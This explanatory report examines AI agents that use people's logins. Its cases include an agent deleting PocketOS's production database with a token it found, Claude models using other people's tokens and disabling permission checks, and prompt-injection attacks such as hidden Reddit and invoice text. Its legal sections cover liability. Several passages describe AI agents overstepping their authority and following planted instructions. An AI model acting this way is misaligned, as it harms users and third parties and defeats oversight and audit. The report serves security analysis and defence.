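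Railway is right that narrower tokens existed, but they might not have prevented the database's deletion. Abdelwahab describes them as limited by where they work, and he mentions no ordinary token that allows domain changes but forbids deletions. A token for managing the live service's domains would have needed access to the production environment, which also contained the volume. Only Railway's OAuth option, intended for outside applications, has what he calls granular permissions.

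The checks designed for people failed much as the dialog box in Dana's accounting system did. A customer who deleted a volume on Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to change their mind, but a deletion through the API took effect at once and nobody could undo it. Abdelwahab explains that deployment scripts had always relied on the API to carry out any authenticated request immediately. That is reasonable for a script, because a programmer decided in advance what it would delete, but the agent came up with its request on the spot.

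Written instructions did not prevent the deletion either. The agent's rules forbade destructive version-control commands unless the user asked for them. When Crane asked it to explain the deletion, it quoted this rule and wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. This explanation, which Crane calls a confession, is text the model generated afterward from the session record, and it may not describe what led to the deletion. The API call, which both Crane and Railway reproduce, is better evidence.

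On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect their cars from rental companies that had no record of them. PocketOS had restored a three-month-old backup, so its customers, the rental companies, could work, but with large gaps in their data. Crane spent the day helping them reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. The "30 hours" in his post is how long he had waited for Railway to tell him whether it could recover the data, not how long the service was down.

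Railway recovered the data, as Crane announced on 27 April, three days after the deletion. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reported that the restoration was apparently complete. Abdelwahab writes that Railway keeps separate off-site disaster copies, and that the deletion had made the backups look unavailable in the customer's interface. The lasting damage was therefore much smaller than Crane feared, but his customers had already lost a Saturday's normal business.

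Railway then changed the API so that deletions take effect after 48 hours, delayed the deletion of backups as well, and promised to make it clearer what each token can do. Abdelwahab writes that the delay now applies to all deletions, but there seem to be exceptions. In June 2026, a Railway customer posting as whoszsubham (2026), in *Accidentally deleted production project + Postgres*, asked for help after deleting a whole project from the command line by mistake. Railway's support staff replied that deletions through the command line or the API were immediate and permanent, and that the 48-hour window applied only to the dashboard. Perhaps the April change covered single volumes and not entire projects, or the support reply was out of date. Either way, a customer whose agent holds a Railway token should not count on the delay.

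### Agents that use credentials they find

A Claude model had taken tokens without permission before the PocketOS incident. In February 2026, NDTV quoted an Anthropic report that described "aggressive acquisition of authentication tokens in internal pilot usage" by Opus 4.6, the model that PocketOS was using. The report also said that the model had sent unauthorised emails to complete tasks, and it called such cases rare.

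A video by Papirus, *Claude Opus 4.6 is Smarter — and Harder to Monitor*, describes two examples from Anthropic's tests. In one, an employee asked the model to submit a code change on the code-sharing site GitHub but had not logged it in. The model searched the system, found another person's access token and used it without asking. In the other, the model had no tool for reaching an internal knowledge base, so it used a token it found on the machine to question a chatbot on the messaging service Slack. Both cases resemble the PocketOS deletion up to the last step, in that the agent lacks access, looks for a credential and uses what it finds. The outcome then depends on what the credential permits.

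Attribution is also worse in the GitHub case than in Dana's example. Dana knows that she has an agent, but the owner of the GitHub token had not shared anything with the model. Any log that identified users by their tokens would have attributed the change to that owner, who had no part in the task.

Later figures suggest that related behaviour is uncommon. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, reports that Mythos 5.1 sometimes worked around safety filters or broken permission checks during internal use at the company, in some cases by overstating what the user had authorised. Very rarely, it started other agents with their permission checks disabled. These events occurred in fewer than 0.01% of the completions Anthropic monitored, and in each case the model was trying to finish the user's task. A completion is a single output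 from the model, and one long task can take hundreds. If a company's agents produce a million completions a month, a rate just under 0.01% would still mean nearly a hundred such events. The figure covers several kinds of workaround and does not show how often the model uses credentials it comes across.

More dramatic cases come from tests of hacking ability. SecurityWeek describes one in which a faulty setup left one of Anthropic's models unable to reach its intended target or quit. The model got onto the open internet and into an outside organisation's system, which it mistook for part of the exercise. It found a stored password, used it to become an administrator, collected more credentials and read one person's private information. It stopped only when its computing budget ran out. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) describes another Anthropic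 test, in which a research model broke into a company's application, recognised that it was outside the exercise, and ended the attack.

These tests are weak evidence of how often an office agent would do the same, because the models had instructions to break into something. But they show how far a capable model can get from one stored password. Axios also reports that the models in these incidents, and in a similar one at OpenAI, seemed intent on completing their assignments rather than pursuing goals of their own. The same was apparently true at PocketOS, where the agent was trying to repair a test environment. An employer therefore can't rely on an agent's good intentions to stop it from using a credential it finds, since that may look like the quickest way to do what the user asked.

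### What a separate identity would have changed

A separate identity for Kiro could have prevented the interruption at Amazon, but only if it came with narrower permissions. If AWS had given Kiro its own identity but the engineer's role, Kiro could still have deleted the same environment. KBY Technologies' *AWS IAM for Agents, Bedrock Gateway and Greenlight* (2026) makes the same point about the agent identities that AWS previewed in December 2026. Somebody could also misconfigure an agent's role, as Amazon says happened with the engineer's. But with a separate role, an administrator can remove the agent's right to delete without removing the engineer's.

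A separate identity would also have let AWS require a second approval for an agent's changes while exempting trusted engineers. AWS instead required peer review for production access in general, which is simpler because it does not depend on telling agents and people apart. A separate identity would have made the log clearer, but the people involved evidently knew that Kiro had made the changes, and their dispute is about the cause. None of the accounts suggests that the interruption lasted 13 hours because AWS had trouble stopping Kiro.

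Giving the Cursor agent its own Railway account might not have prevented the deletion at PocketOS. If that account had been restricted to staging, Railway would have refused the agent's first attempt to delete the volume, but the agent could still have searched the files and found the domain token. Railway would then have carried out the deletion and recorded it under that token, as it did in April, with no mention of the agent's own identity. Quick revocation wouldn't have helped either, because nobody can react to a call that takes nine seconds. The API also gave no caller a period in which to undo a deletion.

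Running the agent as a separate user on the computer's operating system could have saved the database. If that user had no permission to open the developer's other files, the agent would not have found the token. Without this barrier, even an agent with its own restricted cloud account can read any keys the developer has left on the disk.

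## How do attackers exploit an agent that holds a person's access?

The damage at Amazon and PocketOS was unintended, but an attacker can cause the same kind of damage deliberately, either by feeding an agent text that makes it misuse its access or by stealing the credentials it holds.

### The confused deputy

Norm Hardy's 1988 essay *The Confused Deputy* explains how a program can misuse its access on someone else's behalf. It describes an accident about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also kept usage statistics in its own directory, so Tymshare had given it permission to write there. The company's billing records were in the same directory. One customer learned the billing file's name and gave it as the destination for the debugging output. The customer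 didn't have permission to change that file, but the compiler did, so it overwrote the billing records.

The compiler was a deputy because it acted with two sets of authority, one from the customer who ran it and one from Tymshare. Hardy writes that it had "no way to keep them apart". Whenever the compiler opened a file, the operating system checked only whether either set allowed it. Security specialists call this ambient authority, meaning permission that applies to every request a program makes, whatever its purpose. If the compiler could have specified that it was opening the debugging file on the customer's authority, the operating system would have refused.

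Tymshare added a way for programs to do this, but some soon needed more than two kinds of authority, and not all of them concerned files. Hardy also rejected having the compiler check for the billing file's name, because the directory held other sensitive files and some people had good reason to write there. He preferred capabilities, which both identify a file and authorise its use. A customer who wants output in a certain file has to give the compiler a capability for that file, which they can do only if they already have one. Rajani, Garg and Rezk later proved, in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, that capabilities differ fundamentally from conventional access control.

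Dana's agent is in much the same position as the compiler. It reads suppliers' documents and acts with Dana's login, which always carries all of her permissions. When the agent asks to change a bank account number, the request doesn't show whether Dana wanted the change or a supplier's document prompted it.

The agent is also easier to misuse than the compiler. A Tymshare customer could supply only a file name, but anyone with Dana's email address can send an invoice containing whole sentences, without needing an account anywhere. Hardy's remedy is also harder to apply to the agent. A programmer can write a compiler that uses one capability for statistics and another for debugging output, but a language model receives Dana's instructions and the supplier's invoice as one body of text, and it has no line of code where a programmer could tie each action to the right authority.

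### From an invoice to a payment

Suppose an attacker emails Dana an invoice with an instruction in white text on a white background to replace a supplier's bank details. Dana sees an ordinary invoice, but her agent extracts all the text and treats the instruction as part of its job. It opens the supplier's record in the session it already has and saves the new account number. The accounting system checks that the session is valid and that Dana may change bank details. Both checks pass, and the next payment to that supplier goes to the attacker.

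The accounting system worked as its designers intended. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* distinguishes information that may influence an agent's decisions from information that grants authority. In this case, the invoice should influence the amount the agent enters but not authorise a change of bank details. The accounting system can't enforce that distinction because it receives only a request from Dana.

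Many attackers want information instead of money. Willison's *GitHub MCP Exploited* uses "lethal trifecta" for an agent that can access private data, read text from strangers and send information out. Muruaga's *Bounded Agents* (2026) shows why ordinary permissions don't prevent the resulting leaks. An agent allowed to read confidential documents and send external email can leak a document by doing one after the other, without violating either permission. An office worker's login usually allows all of this, because the job involves reading mail from strangers, opening confidential files and writing to people outside the company.

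The attacker doesn't need to know anything about Dana either. Anthropic points out that the same email can go to a thousand inboxes and affect every agent that summarises it.

### Two demonstrations from 2025

In August 2025, researchers at Brave, a browser company developing its own agent, published an attack on Comet, a competing browser from Perplexity. Comet had a built-in agent that could work on any site where the user was logged in. *Agentic Browser Security*, by Chaikin and Sahib, describes a demonstration in which a user opens a Reddit page and clicks a button to have Comet summarise it. One of the comments contains hidden instructions, which the agent follows with no further action from the user. It looks up the user's email address in their Perplexity account, requests a one-time login code, reads the code in the user's Gmail and posts both the address and the code as a reply on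 Reddit. The attacker can then take over the Perplexity account.

Browsers have long prevented one website from reading a user's data on another. Chaikin and Sahib explain that this protection is useless here because the agent visits each site itself, with the user's full privileges, so the attack did not require Reddit to read anything from Gmail.

Brave reported the flaw on 25 July. Perplexity released an incomplete fix within two days, and a test on 13 August suggested that the flaw was closed. Brave's researchers published the details a week later, then found that Perplexity still had not fully prevented this kind of attack and reported it again. They recommended keeping agent browsing separate from ordinary browsing and asking the user before any sensitive action. Sahib writes in *Prompt injections in agentic browsers* that Brave's later disclosures showed the problem was not limited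 to one company, and that OpenAI adopted several of the recommendations in ChatGPT Atlas.

Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (May 2025) described a similar attack on developers. GitHub's official MCP server lets an agent work with the code repositories in a user's account, including private ones. Anyone can file an issue, such as a bug report, on a public repository. The researchers planted instructions in an issue on a public repository for a Pac-Man game. Then, acting as the owner, they asked an agent running Claude 4 Opus to look at the open issues. The agent read the account's private repositories and published information from them in the public one, including the owner's salary and plans to move to South America. The application they used asks for confirmation before each action by default, but Invariant Labs notes that many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching what the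 agent does.

heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* stresses that the attack did not rely on a bug in the server. The agent could reach the private repositories because the server worked on the user's account. Invariant Labs concluded that GitHub could not solve the problem by patching the server, and recommended limiting an agent to one repository per session. The company sells software that enforces such rules, but the advice is sound. With a token for the public repository alone, the agent might have obeyed the planted instructions and still found nothing private to publish.

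GitHub (2025) announced in August that the server would scan the agent's requests involving public repositories and block those that contain exposed secrets, such as access tokens. This makes it harder to steal a key this way. GitHub acknowledges that the scan doesn't stop leaks of other data, so it probably wouldn't have blocked the salary and the moving plans.

### How often attacks succeed now

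Models have become much harder to deceive since then. Developers measure this by the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which an agent carries out the planted instruction. Anthropic publishes detailed figures for Claude Fable 5.1, which it released in September 2026. It has since released a successor, which *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses. The table gives the attack success rate for Fable 5.1 and the number of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded.

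| Type of agent | Scenarios | Attempts per scenario | Without injection safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browser | 110 | 10 | 2.64% of attempts, 10 scenarios | 0%, none |
| Desktop applications | 14 | 200 | 0.07% of attempts, 2 scenarios | 0.07%, 2 scenarios |
| Coding, earlier attacker | 40 | 200 | 9.26% of attempts, 31 scenarios | 2.05%, 18 scenarios |
| Coding, stronger attacker | 40 | 200 | 56.87% of attempts, 38 scenarios | 12.80%, 36 scenarios |

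The safeguards include probes, which inspect incoming content for planted instructions before the model acts on it. In the browser test, a second program also blocks actions that look dangerous.

The browser result is very good, but it doesn't rule out successful attacks. The test used attacks that had worked on an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and nobody had adapted them to Fable 5.1. Even for attacks of this kind, no successes in 1,100 independent attempts would be consistent with a true success rate of up to about 0.27%, at 95% confidence.

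The coding tests, by contrast, overstate the risk. The security firm Gray Swan had trained the automated attacker on the same 40 scenarios used in the tests. Anthropic calls this deliberately permissive, since real attackers usually don't know the exact setup they are attacking and risk detection every time they fail. Most of the answers also came from an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, because Anthropic passes it any request that looks like hacking. In the test with the earlier attacker, Opus 4.8 handled 95% of the requests that received a valid response. None of the attacks succeeded on the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. But customers get the same substitution, so the higher figures are the relevant ones for a company that uses the product.

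Gray Swan compares models from different developers using a benchmark it created with British and American government institutes and several AI companies. The benchmark uses 1,804 attacks that had worked on a range of models, in 37 scenarios. Against Fable 5.1, an attacker succeeds 0.1% of the time with one attempt and 1.0% with fifteen. With fifteen attempts, the success rate is 9.2% against Gemini 3.7 Flash, the most resistant model from another developer, and between 24% and 53% against most others. The comparison is not quite even, because Gray Swan tested the Claude models with Anthropic's general blocking filters switched on, and Anthropic doesn't know what safeguards the other models had.

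Such rates also depend heavily on which attacks are tested. The Decoder reported a rate of 2.0% for Claude Opus 5 on this benchmark after fifteen attempts. In September, after the benchmark grew by nine scenarios and 670 attacks, Anthropic reported 4.8% for the same model.

TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that in OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6 rarely fails when an attacker types the instructions into the chat, but fails more often when they arrive through tools and outside content. Dana's forger would have to use the second route, since he has no access to her chat with the agent.

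Browser agents have nevertheless improved quickly. With safeguards on, Anthropic measured a rate of 1.4% for Claude Opus 4.5, and VentureBeat reports 0.5% for Opus 4.8, which Anthropic released in May 2026. The tests changed, so these figures and the latest 0% aren't exactly comparable.

### Why small rates still matter

An attacker can try more than once. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. At the 0.5% success rate that VentureBeat reports for Opus 4.8, the chance of at least one success is about 63% in 200 attempts and over 99% in a thousand.

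Real attempts are often not independent. VentureBeat reports that a single attack on Claude Opus 4.6 in a test with desktop applications succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. If attempts were independent, at least one would be practically certain to succeed after about two dozen, but the measured rate after 200 was 78.6%. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports the same pattern for an older model, with a success rate of 4.7% for one attempt and 63% for 100, compared with the 99% expected if attempts were independent. In Anthropic's coding test with the earlier attacker and safeguards on, the success rate was 2.05% per attempt. At that rate, 200 independent attempts per scenario should have produced at least one success in 39 of the 40 scenarios, but attacks succeeded in only 18.

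The likely reason is that some setups are much weaker than others. Suppose 10% of attacks succeed against the agent at one company in twenty, and none succeed against the agents at the other nineteen. The average success rate is 0.5%. An attacker who picks one of these companies at random and sends it 200 attacks has only about a 5% chance of success, because he has probably picked a company where no attack works. If he sends one attack to each of 200 companies, his chance of at least one success is about 63%, as in the formula. The formula therefore suits mass mailings better than a campaign against one company.

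Attempts can also depend on one another in ways that help the attacker. He can learn from his failures and improve the text, and the difference between the two coding attackers shows how much a better attack can achieve against the same model. Many companies also run the same model, so a text that works on one agent may work on thousands of others the same day. The average rate might then be low for months and still be a poor guide to the worst day. Defenders can learn too, and may block a sender after a few failed attempts.

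All of these rates apply only once an agent has encountered an attack. They don't measure how often an ordinary office agent encounters one, and without that number nobody can use them to calculate the yearly risk to Dana's employer.

### Theft of the credentials that agents hold

An agent's credentials have to be somewhere it can reach, such as a settings file, a browser profile or the computer's memory. An attacker who can read that location can copy the credentials and use them from their own computer, without having to deceive the model. The agent's probes, confirmation requests and instructions have no effect there, and switching off the agent doesn't stop the attacker.

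*The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) documents a flaw in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. When a developer opens an unfamiliar repository, Claude Code asks whether to trust it. The flaw (CVE-2026-21852) let a malicious repository send out the developer's data, including Anthropic API keys, before the developer had answered. The US National Vulnerability Database rates its severity 7.5 out of 10, and Anthropic fixed it in version 2.0.65. There is no known theft that used the flaw. A stolen Anthropic API key would mainly let the thief run Anthropic's models at the developer's expense.

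Similar weaknesses appear to be common. At Pwn2Own Berlin 2026, a hacking contest, competitors demonstrated vulnerabilities in Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Cursor. The rules excluded attacks that only persuade a model to do something and attacks that work only when the user has turned off permission checks. Rashidi does not report that the winning entries took credentials, but an outsider who can run code with an agent's rights can usually read any keys that the agent can read. In August 2025, criminals exploited stored access on a large scale, using tokens stolen from the chat tool Salesloft Drift to get into its customers' Salesforce data.

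What a thief can do depends on which credentials the agent held. A thief with a token that permits only invoice entry until six o'clock can enter false invoices until then. With Dana's password, he can also change bank details and read every record open to her, until somebody changes the password. If her employer uses one login for many applications, the password may open those too, along with any other account where she reused it. A second check at login, such as a code on her phone, may stop a thief who has only the password, but it often won't stop one who has copied the session cookie from her browser, because Dana has already passed the check for that session.

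Some tokens give more access than they appear to. An attacker with read-only access to Dana's mail could get into Dana's other accounts, because many services send login codes and password-reset links by email. In Brave's demonstration, one message in the user's Gmail was enough to expose a different account. The domain token at PocketOS could be used to delete a database. A token is safer than a password only if it is actually limited in what it permits and how long it lasts.

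### Which faults come from sharing

Credential sharing relates differently to each of three faults that accounts of these attacks often treat as one: the model obeys hostile text, its access is too broad, and that access looks like the person's own.

Dana's agent would be just as likely to follow the white sentence in the forged invoice if it had its own account, and the success rates above would be the same. Muruaga argues that the security consequences of prompt injection are nonetheless a problem of authorization, since an agent with no means of contacting outsiders cannot send them documents, whatever it reads. This is right about the worst that can happen, but Muruaga also accepts that limits on authority can't determine whether a permitted action is the right one. An agent can be fooled into approving a forged invoice that is within its limit, so a company still needs a model that resists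 hostile text.

Sharing usually makes excessive access worse. The forged invoice could redirect a payment only because Dana's login includes the right to change bank details. But access can also be too broad without any impersonation. The customer's trick worked on the Tymshare compiler even though the compiler had its own permission and the operating system could tell which program was writing to the billing file. The same trick would work on invoice-agent if it had all of Dana's rights.

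The only fault that impersonation causes directly is that the agent's actions look like Dana's. This doesn't help the forger get his text into the agent, but it rules out some defences. For example, the system can't hold the agent's changes to bank details until a person confirms them while letting Dana's own changes through. Afterwards, the log shows Dana entering the forger's account number, and she may have to convince her employer that she wasn't his accomplice.

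The GitHub attack would still have made the salary public if GitHub had recorded the agent under its own name, as long as the agent kept its access to the private repositories. Sharing a person's account matters more after someone steals the credentials. An agent with its own account might always connect from the same server and do the same few things, so a login from another country would stand out at once. Dana travels, works from home and occasionally does something unusual, so a thief with her password can go unnoticed for much longer.

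## Who is legally responsible for what an agent does under a person's login?

When an agent makes a mistake under Dana's login, the log shows her name, but who has to pay for the mistake or answer for it in court depends on who is complaining. A website may object to the agent's presence, a customer may dispute a payment with her bank, and an auditor may ask an employer to prove which employee did what. Legislators and regulators wrote most of the relevant rules before AI agents existed, so courts now have to decide whether words such as "access" and "person" cover software.

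### How Amazon came to sue Perplexity

The first US appeals court ruling on agents and the federal anti-hacking law concerns Comet, the browser that Brave's researchers attacked through a Reddit comment.

According to *Demand to Cease and Desist*, a letter from Amazon's lawyer to Perplexity (Kaba, 2025), Perplexity was placing customers' orders in November 2024 through a few Amazon accounts that it managed itself. It stopped when Amazon objected. In August 2025, Amazon found the agent in Perplexity's Comet browser working inside customers' own accounts while the browser presented itself as Google Chrome. Perplexity refused to label the agent, so Amazon blocked it. Within 24 hours, Kaba writes, Perplexity had released a version that got around the block.

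Amazon sued Perplexity on 4 November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, and a similar Californian law. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*, a company suing under the CFAA must show that the defendant intentionally accessed a protected computer without authorization, or exceeded the authorization it had, and obtained information. It must also show a loss of at least $5,000 within a year. Amazon argued in its complaint that a trespass is no less unlawful because it "involves code rather than a lockpick", as quoted in Insurance Journal's *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over ‘Agentic’ Shopping Tool* (2025).

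On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney of the federal district court in San Francisco ordered Perplexity to keep its agent out of the protected areas of Amazon's store while the case continued. She found that Amazon was likely to win because it had not authorised the agent, even if its customers had. The Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit suspended the order before it took effect, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

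### The argument over security

Amazon argued that a website can protect its customers only if it knows when an agent is using their accounts. Kaba cited reports that attackers could make Comet disclose users' data. He also complained that Perplexity's terms let it collect passwords and payment details while disclaiming responsibility for their security. In a public statement, Amazon compared shopping agents to food delivery apps, which it said respect restaurants' decisions about whether to take part.

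Perplexity compared its agent to an employee. In a blog post quoted by CX Dive, it said that Amazon "does not believe in your right to hire labor". According to Digital Commerce 360 (2025), Perplexity also said in the post that Comet stores credentials only on the user's device and that Amazon cared more about showing customers ads and sponsored results.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, supported Perplexity in the appeal, along with the maker of Firefox and three other organisations. *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (McSherry, Noble and Crocker, 2026) explains that only the browser on the user's computer handles the Amazon login, and that it keeps the password and session cookie there, as other browsers do, and never sends the password to Perplexity. The brief warns that Amazon's reading of the CFAA would let companies veto the tools people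 use to view public web pages.

The point about storage addresses the risk that thieves might steal passwords from Perplexity, but not the risk of prompt injection. In Brave's demonstration, the agent misused sessions that were already open, so it made no difference where Comet kept the passwords. Other private data, such as order details, can leave the device in the screenshots the agent sends to Perplexity's servers.

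Amazon's argument also has a weakness, because a label would not have stopped the agent from obeying planted instructions. It would have let Amazon block the agent or ask for extra confirmation before a purchase. Amazon has commercial as well as security reasons to keep other companies' shopping agents out.

### Why the court held that the user accesses Amazon

The Ninth Circuit cancelled the injunction on 4 August 2026. The court first had to determine who had "accessed" Amazon's computers, and its answer depended on how Comet works. It did not decide whether Amazon could overrule its customers' permission.

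When a user asks Comet to find a product, the agent takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site. The browser on the user's computer then requests the next page from Amazon. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly. The court concluded that the user accesses Amazon with the agent's help and that Perplexity does not access it.

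The agent could not be the intruder either, because the CFAA punishes "whoever" accesses a computer unlawfully, and the court read "whoever" to mean a person. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) quotes the court: "However advanced the Assistant currently is, it is a tool ...".

Amazon had relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, which the same court decided in 2016. Power Ventures ran a site that brought a user's social network accounts together, and it accessed Facebook accounts with their owners' permission. Facebook told the company to stop and blocked it. Power Ventures got around the block, and the court held it liable. The judges compared the company to someone who borrows a friend's key to a safe deposit box and brings a shotgun to the bank. Once the bank has banned him, he needs more than the friend's permission to come back.

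The two cases look very similar. In both, users consented, the platform objected and the company got past a block. Cooley explains that the court relied on a technical difference: Power Ventures' own systems caused messages to go out on Facebook without first passing through a user's computer. Ropes & Gray, another law firm, adds that the 2016 decision was mainly about authorization and assumed, without much analysis, that Power Ventures had accessed Facebook. The decision therefore gave the judges little guidance on what access means.

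At the hearing in June, Judge Eric Tung said that one could also describe the user as "giving the key to Perplexity", which then enters Amazon's computers, according to a Reuters report carried by Stockopedia. He added that much of the case depended on the proper analogy.

The court was also cautious because the CFAA is a criminal law, and courts resolve doubts about criminal laws in favour of the accused. If Perplexity's access had been illegal, customers who used Comet might have committed a crime by helping. The court was unconvinced by Amazon's cybersecurity concerns. It also found that Amazon's other evidence of harm, such as the risk that the agent might not choose the best price, was weak and abstract.

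### What the ruling left open

The court limited its opinion, writing that "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI." It interpreted "access" in two anti-hacking laws, based on the evidence available before a trial. It left open claims under contract or tort law (the law of civil wrongs), and said in a footnote that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service for users. Cooley expects that the result could differ for a more autonomous agent, or for one whose maker's servers contact the website directly.

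Amazon petitioned the court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposed website owners and the public to the "rogue actions and unintended consequences" of agents (quoted in MLex, *Amazon asks US appeals court to revisit case against Perplexity AI*, 2026). The court refused on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

Eleven days later, Amazon filed an amended complaint that accuses Perplexity of misleading the Ninth Circuit. According to *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026), Amazon says that Perplexity's own servers contradicted what the company told the judges. The ruling is based on a description of what Comet and those servers do, so Amazon may be able to revive the hacking claim if it can show that the description was wrong. For now, Constantin reports, Amazon is relying on contract law.

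Amazon used the same approach against Meta, whose assistant Muse it began blocking on 20 September. Customers who sent Muse to the store saw a message that an "unauthorized AI agent" violated the conditions of use "to which our customers have agreed". Amazon says Muse does not identify itself and appears to capture and store customers' credentials. Meta says Muse can use what customers share but cannot see their passwords.

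A company can win a breach-of-contract claim over the use of its site even when that use doesn't violate anti-hacking law. In *hiQ v. LinkedIn*, the Ninth Circuit held that collecting public data from LinkedIn was not unauthorised access under the CFAA. But as Ropes & Gray recounts, the district court later found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, and the case ended with $500,000 in damages and a permanent injunction against hiQ.

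A contract also binds the customer who accepted it. In comments published with McCarthy's post, Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, asks whether Amazon could now bring claims against Perplexity's users. A lawsuit against an ordinary shopper seems unlikely, partly because a website can close the account instead.

For Dana, the ruling matters most when her agent uses the supplier's portal. If the agent runs in a browser on her own computer, then in the Ninth Circuit Dana is probably the one accessing the portal, not the agent's maker. If the browser runs on the maker's servers, those servers contact the portal directly, and the maker's position is closer to that of Power Ventures. Either way, the supplier can forbid agents in the portal's terms.

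The ruling also gives agent makers a legal reason to adopt a design that security researchers distrust. WSGR, a law firm, advises makers to avoid direct connections between their own computers and the websites their agents use. The easiest way to do this is to put the agent in the user's everyday browser, where the user is already logged in to websites, but Brave's researchers recommended keeping agent browsing separate. A separate browser on the user's computer would follow both recommendations, but it is less convenient. The CFAA ruling also gives makers no reason to label their agents, since Comet's disguise as Chrome had no bearing on who accessed Amazon.

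### When an agent spends too much

Suppose Dana also uses a shopping agent at home. She gives it her debit card details and tells it to buy headphones for no more than $50, and it buys a pair for $500. In the United States, Regulation E, which implements the Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978, largely determines whether her bank has to refund her.

The regulation defines an unauthorised transfer as one initiated "by a person other than the consumer without actual authority", from which the consumer receives no benefit. A transfer does not count as unauthorised if the consumer gave that person an access device, unless she has told the bank that the person may no longer make transfers. *Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act* (Benton, 2025) quotes the definition of an access device as a "card, code, or other means of access" to the account,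 which is broad enough to include a password. Under the official commentary on the regulation, the consumer is fully liable if she gives an access device to a family member or co-worker who then spends more than she allowed.

If the same rule applies to the agent, Dana pays the full $500. If a thief had stolen her card and bought the headphones, she would have owed at most $50, provided she told the bank within two business days of learning of the theft. Benton notes that a bank can't raise this amount because a customer was negligent, even if she wrote her PIN on the card. Dana would have been better protected if she had carelessly lost the card than if she had given it to an unreliable agent. The rule makes some sense, since she chose the agent and the bank couldn't have known about her $50 spending limit.

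The benefit condition is another obstacle, because Dana now has a pair of headphones. Lande (2026), in *New Reg E Liability*, expects this to be an issue for consumers who dispute an agent's purchase. Dana's best remedy may be to return the headphones. She can also tell the bank that the agent may no longer pay with her card, but this protects her only against later purchases.

A credit card would give her slightly more protection. The law firm Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* explains that a credit card payment is authorised if whoever made it had actual, implied or apparent authority, which arguably covers an agent that exceeded its instructions. But the customer can also dispute goods that she did not accept or that the seller did not deliver as agreed. If she succeeds, the seller usually bears the loss.

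Regulation E does not protect Dana's employer, because it covers only consumers' accounts. For company payments, a bank and its customer can agree on a commercially reasonable security procedure. Goodwin writes that if the bank follows that procedure in good faith, the payment generally binds the customer even if nobody authorised it. So if the agent approves a forged invoice through Dana's login and the bank follows the procedure, the employer will normally bear the loss unless it can recover the money from the forger or the agent's maker.

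### Is an agent a "person"?

Goodwin regards the division of losses between customers and banks as "largely settled". In its view, customers who share their credentials with another person or an AI bear the resulting losses, unless they have told the bank that the permission has ended or the bank broke its own security procedures.

The Consumer Bankers Association's *Agentic AI Payments* (2026) is more cautious than Goodwin, saying that the usual limits on consumers' liability "may not apply when agents are involved" and that consumers "may be liable" for their agents' mistakes. Both think the customer will probably bear the loss, and they disagree mainly about how certain this is. The association represents banks, which would benefit from a firm rule against the customer, so its unwillingness to call the rule certain is some evidence that the question is unsettled. Lande, who writes for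 banks, also treats the question as open and warns that banks may end up covering agents' errors. Goodwin cites no court decision about a payment by an agent.

Some of the uncertainty comes from the word "person", which Regulation E defines as a natural person or an organisation, so software does not qualify. The exception applies only if Dana gave her card to a person, but a transfer is unauthorised in the first place only if a person other than Dana initiated it. She therefore pays for the headphones on either reading. If the agent is only a tool, she made the payment herself and it was never unauthorised. If the company that runs the agent is the person, the exception applies because she gave that company her card.

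The Ninth Circuit's view that Comet's agent is a tool does not settle who is legally responsible for the agent's actions under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act. The court was interpreting "whoever" in a criminal law and resolving doubts in the defendant's favour. The Act protects consumers, and courts tend to read such laws in their favour.

The customer has a better case if a stranger caused the payment, but the law is not "largely settled" here, as it is in the headphones case. Suppose hidden text on a web page makes Dana's agent send $500 to a fraudster. Under the official commentary, a transfer is unauthorized if someone obtained the access device from the consumer through fraud or robbery. This fraudster never had Dana's card and only manipulated the agent that did. Dana could argue that the fraudster initiated the transfer and that she gave him nothing. Her bank could reply that her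 own agent initiated it with a card she had supplied. The Act requires the bank to prove authorization, but the bank's records would show an ordinary payment with the correct details.

Even if the bank owes her nothing, Dana may have a claim against the company that provides the agent. Goodwin considers this the riskier kind of dispute, because no statute resolves it and the answer depends on what the user said, what the agent understood and what records exist. A written limit of $50 is good evidence, but Goodwin gives a harder example, in which an agent books a flight that meets all of the user's criteria but leaves one hour to clear customs, recheck bags and catch the connecting flight. The user never specified a longer connection, but could argue that the ticket obviously had to be usable. Visa now requires providers of agent payments to register, verify the user's instruction and keep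 records, which should make it easier to establish what the user asked for.

### Rules that require an account for each person

An employer can also get in trouble with a regulator or an auditor even if the agent has done no harm. Several rules require a separate login or signature for every user so that records show who did what. These rules bind the employer regardless of who made the agent. They don't mention AI agents, so how they apply to them depends on each rule's wording.

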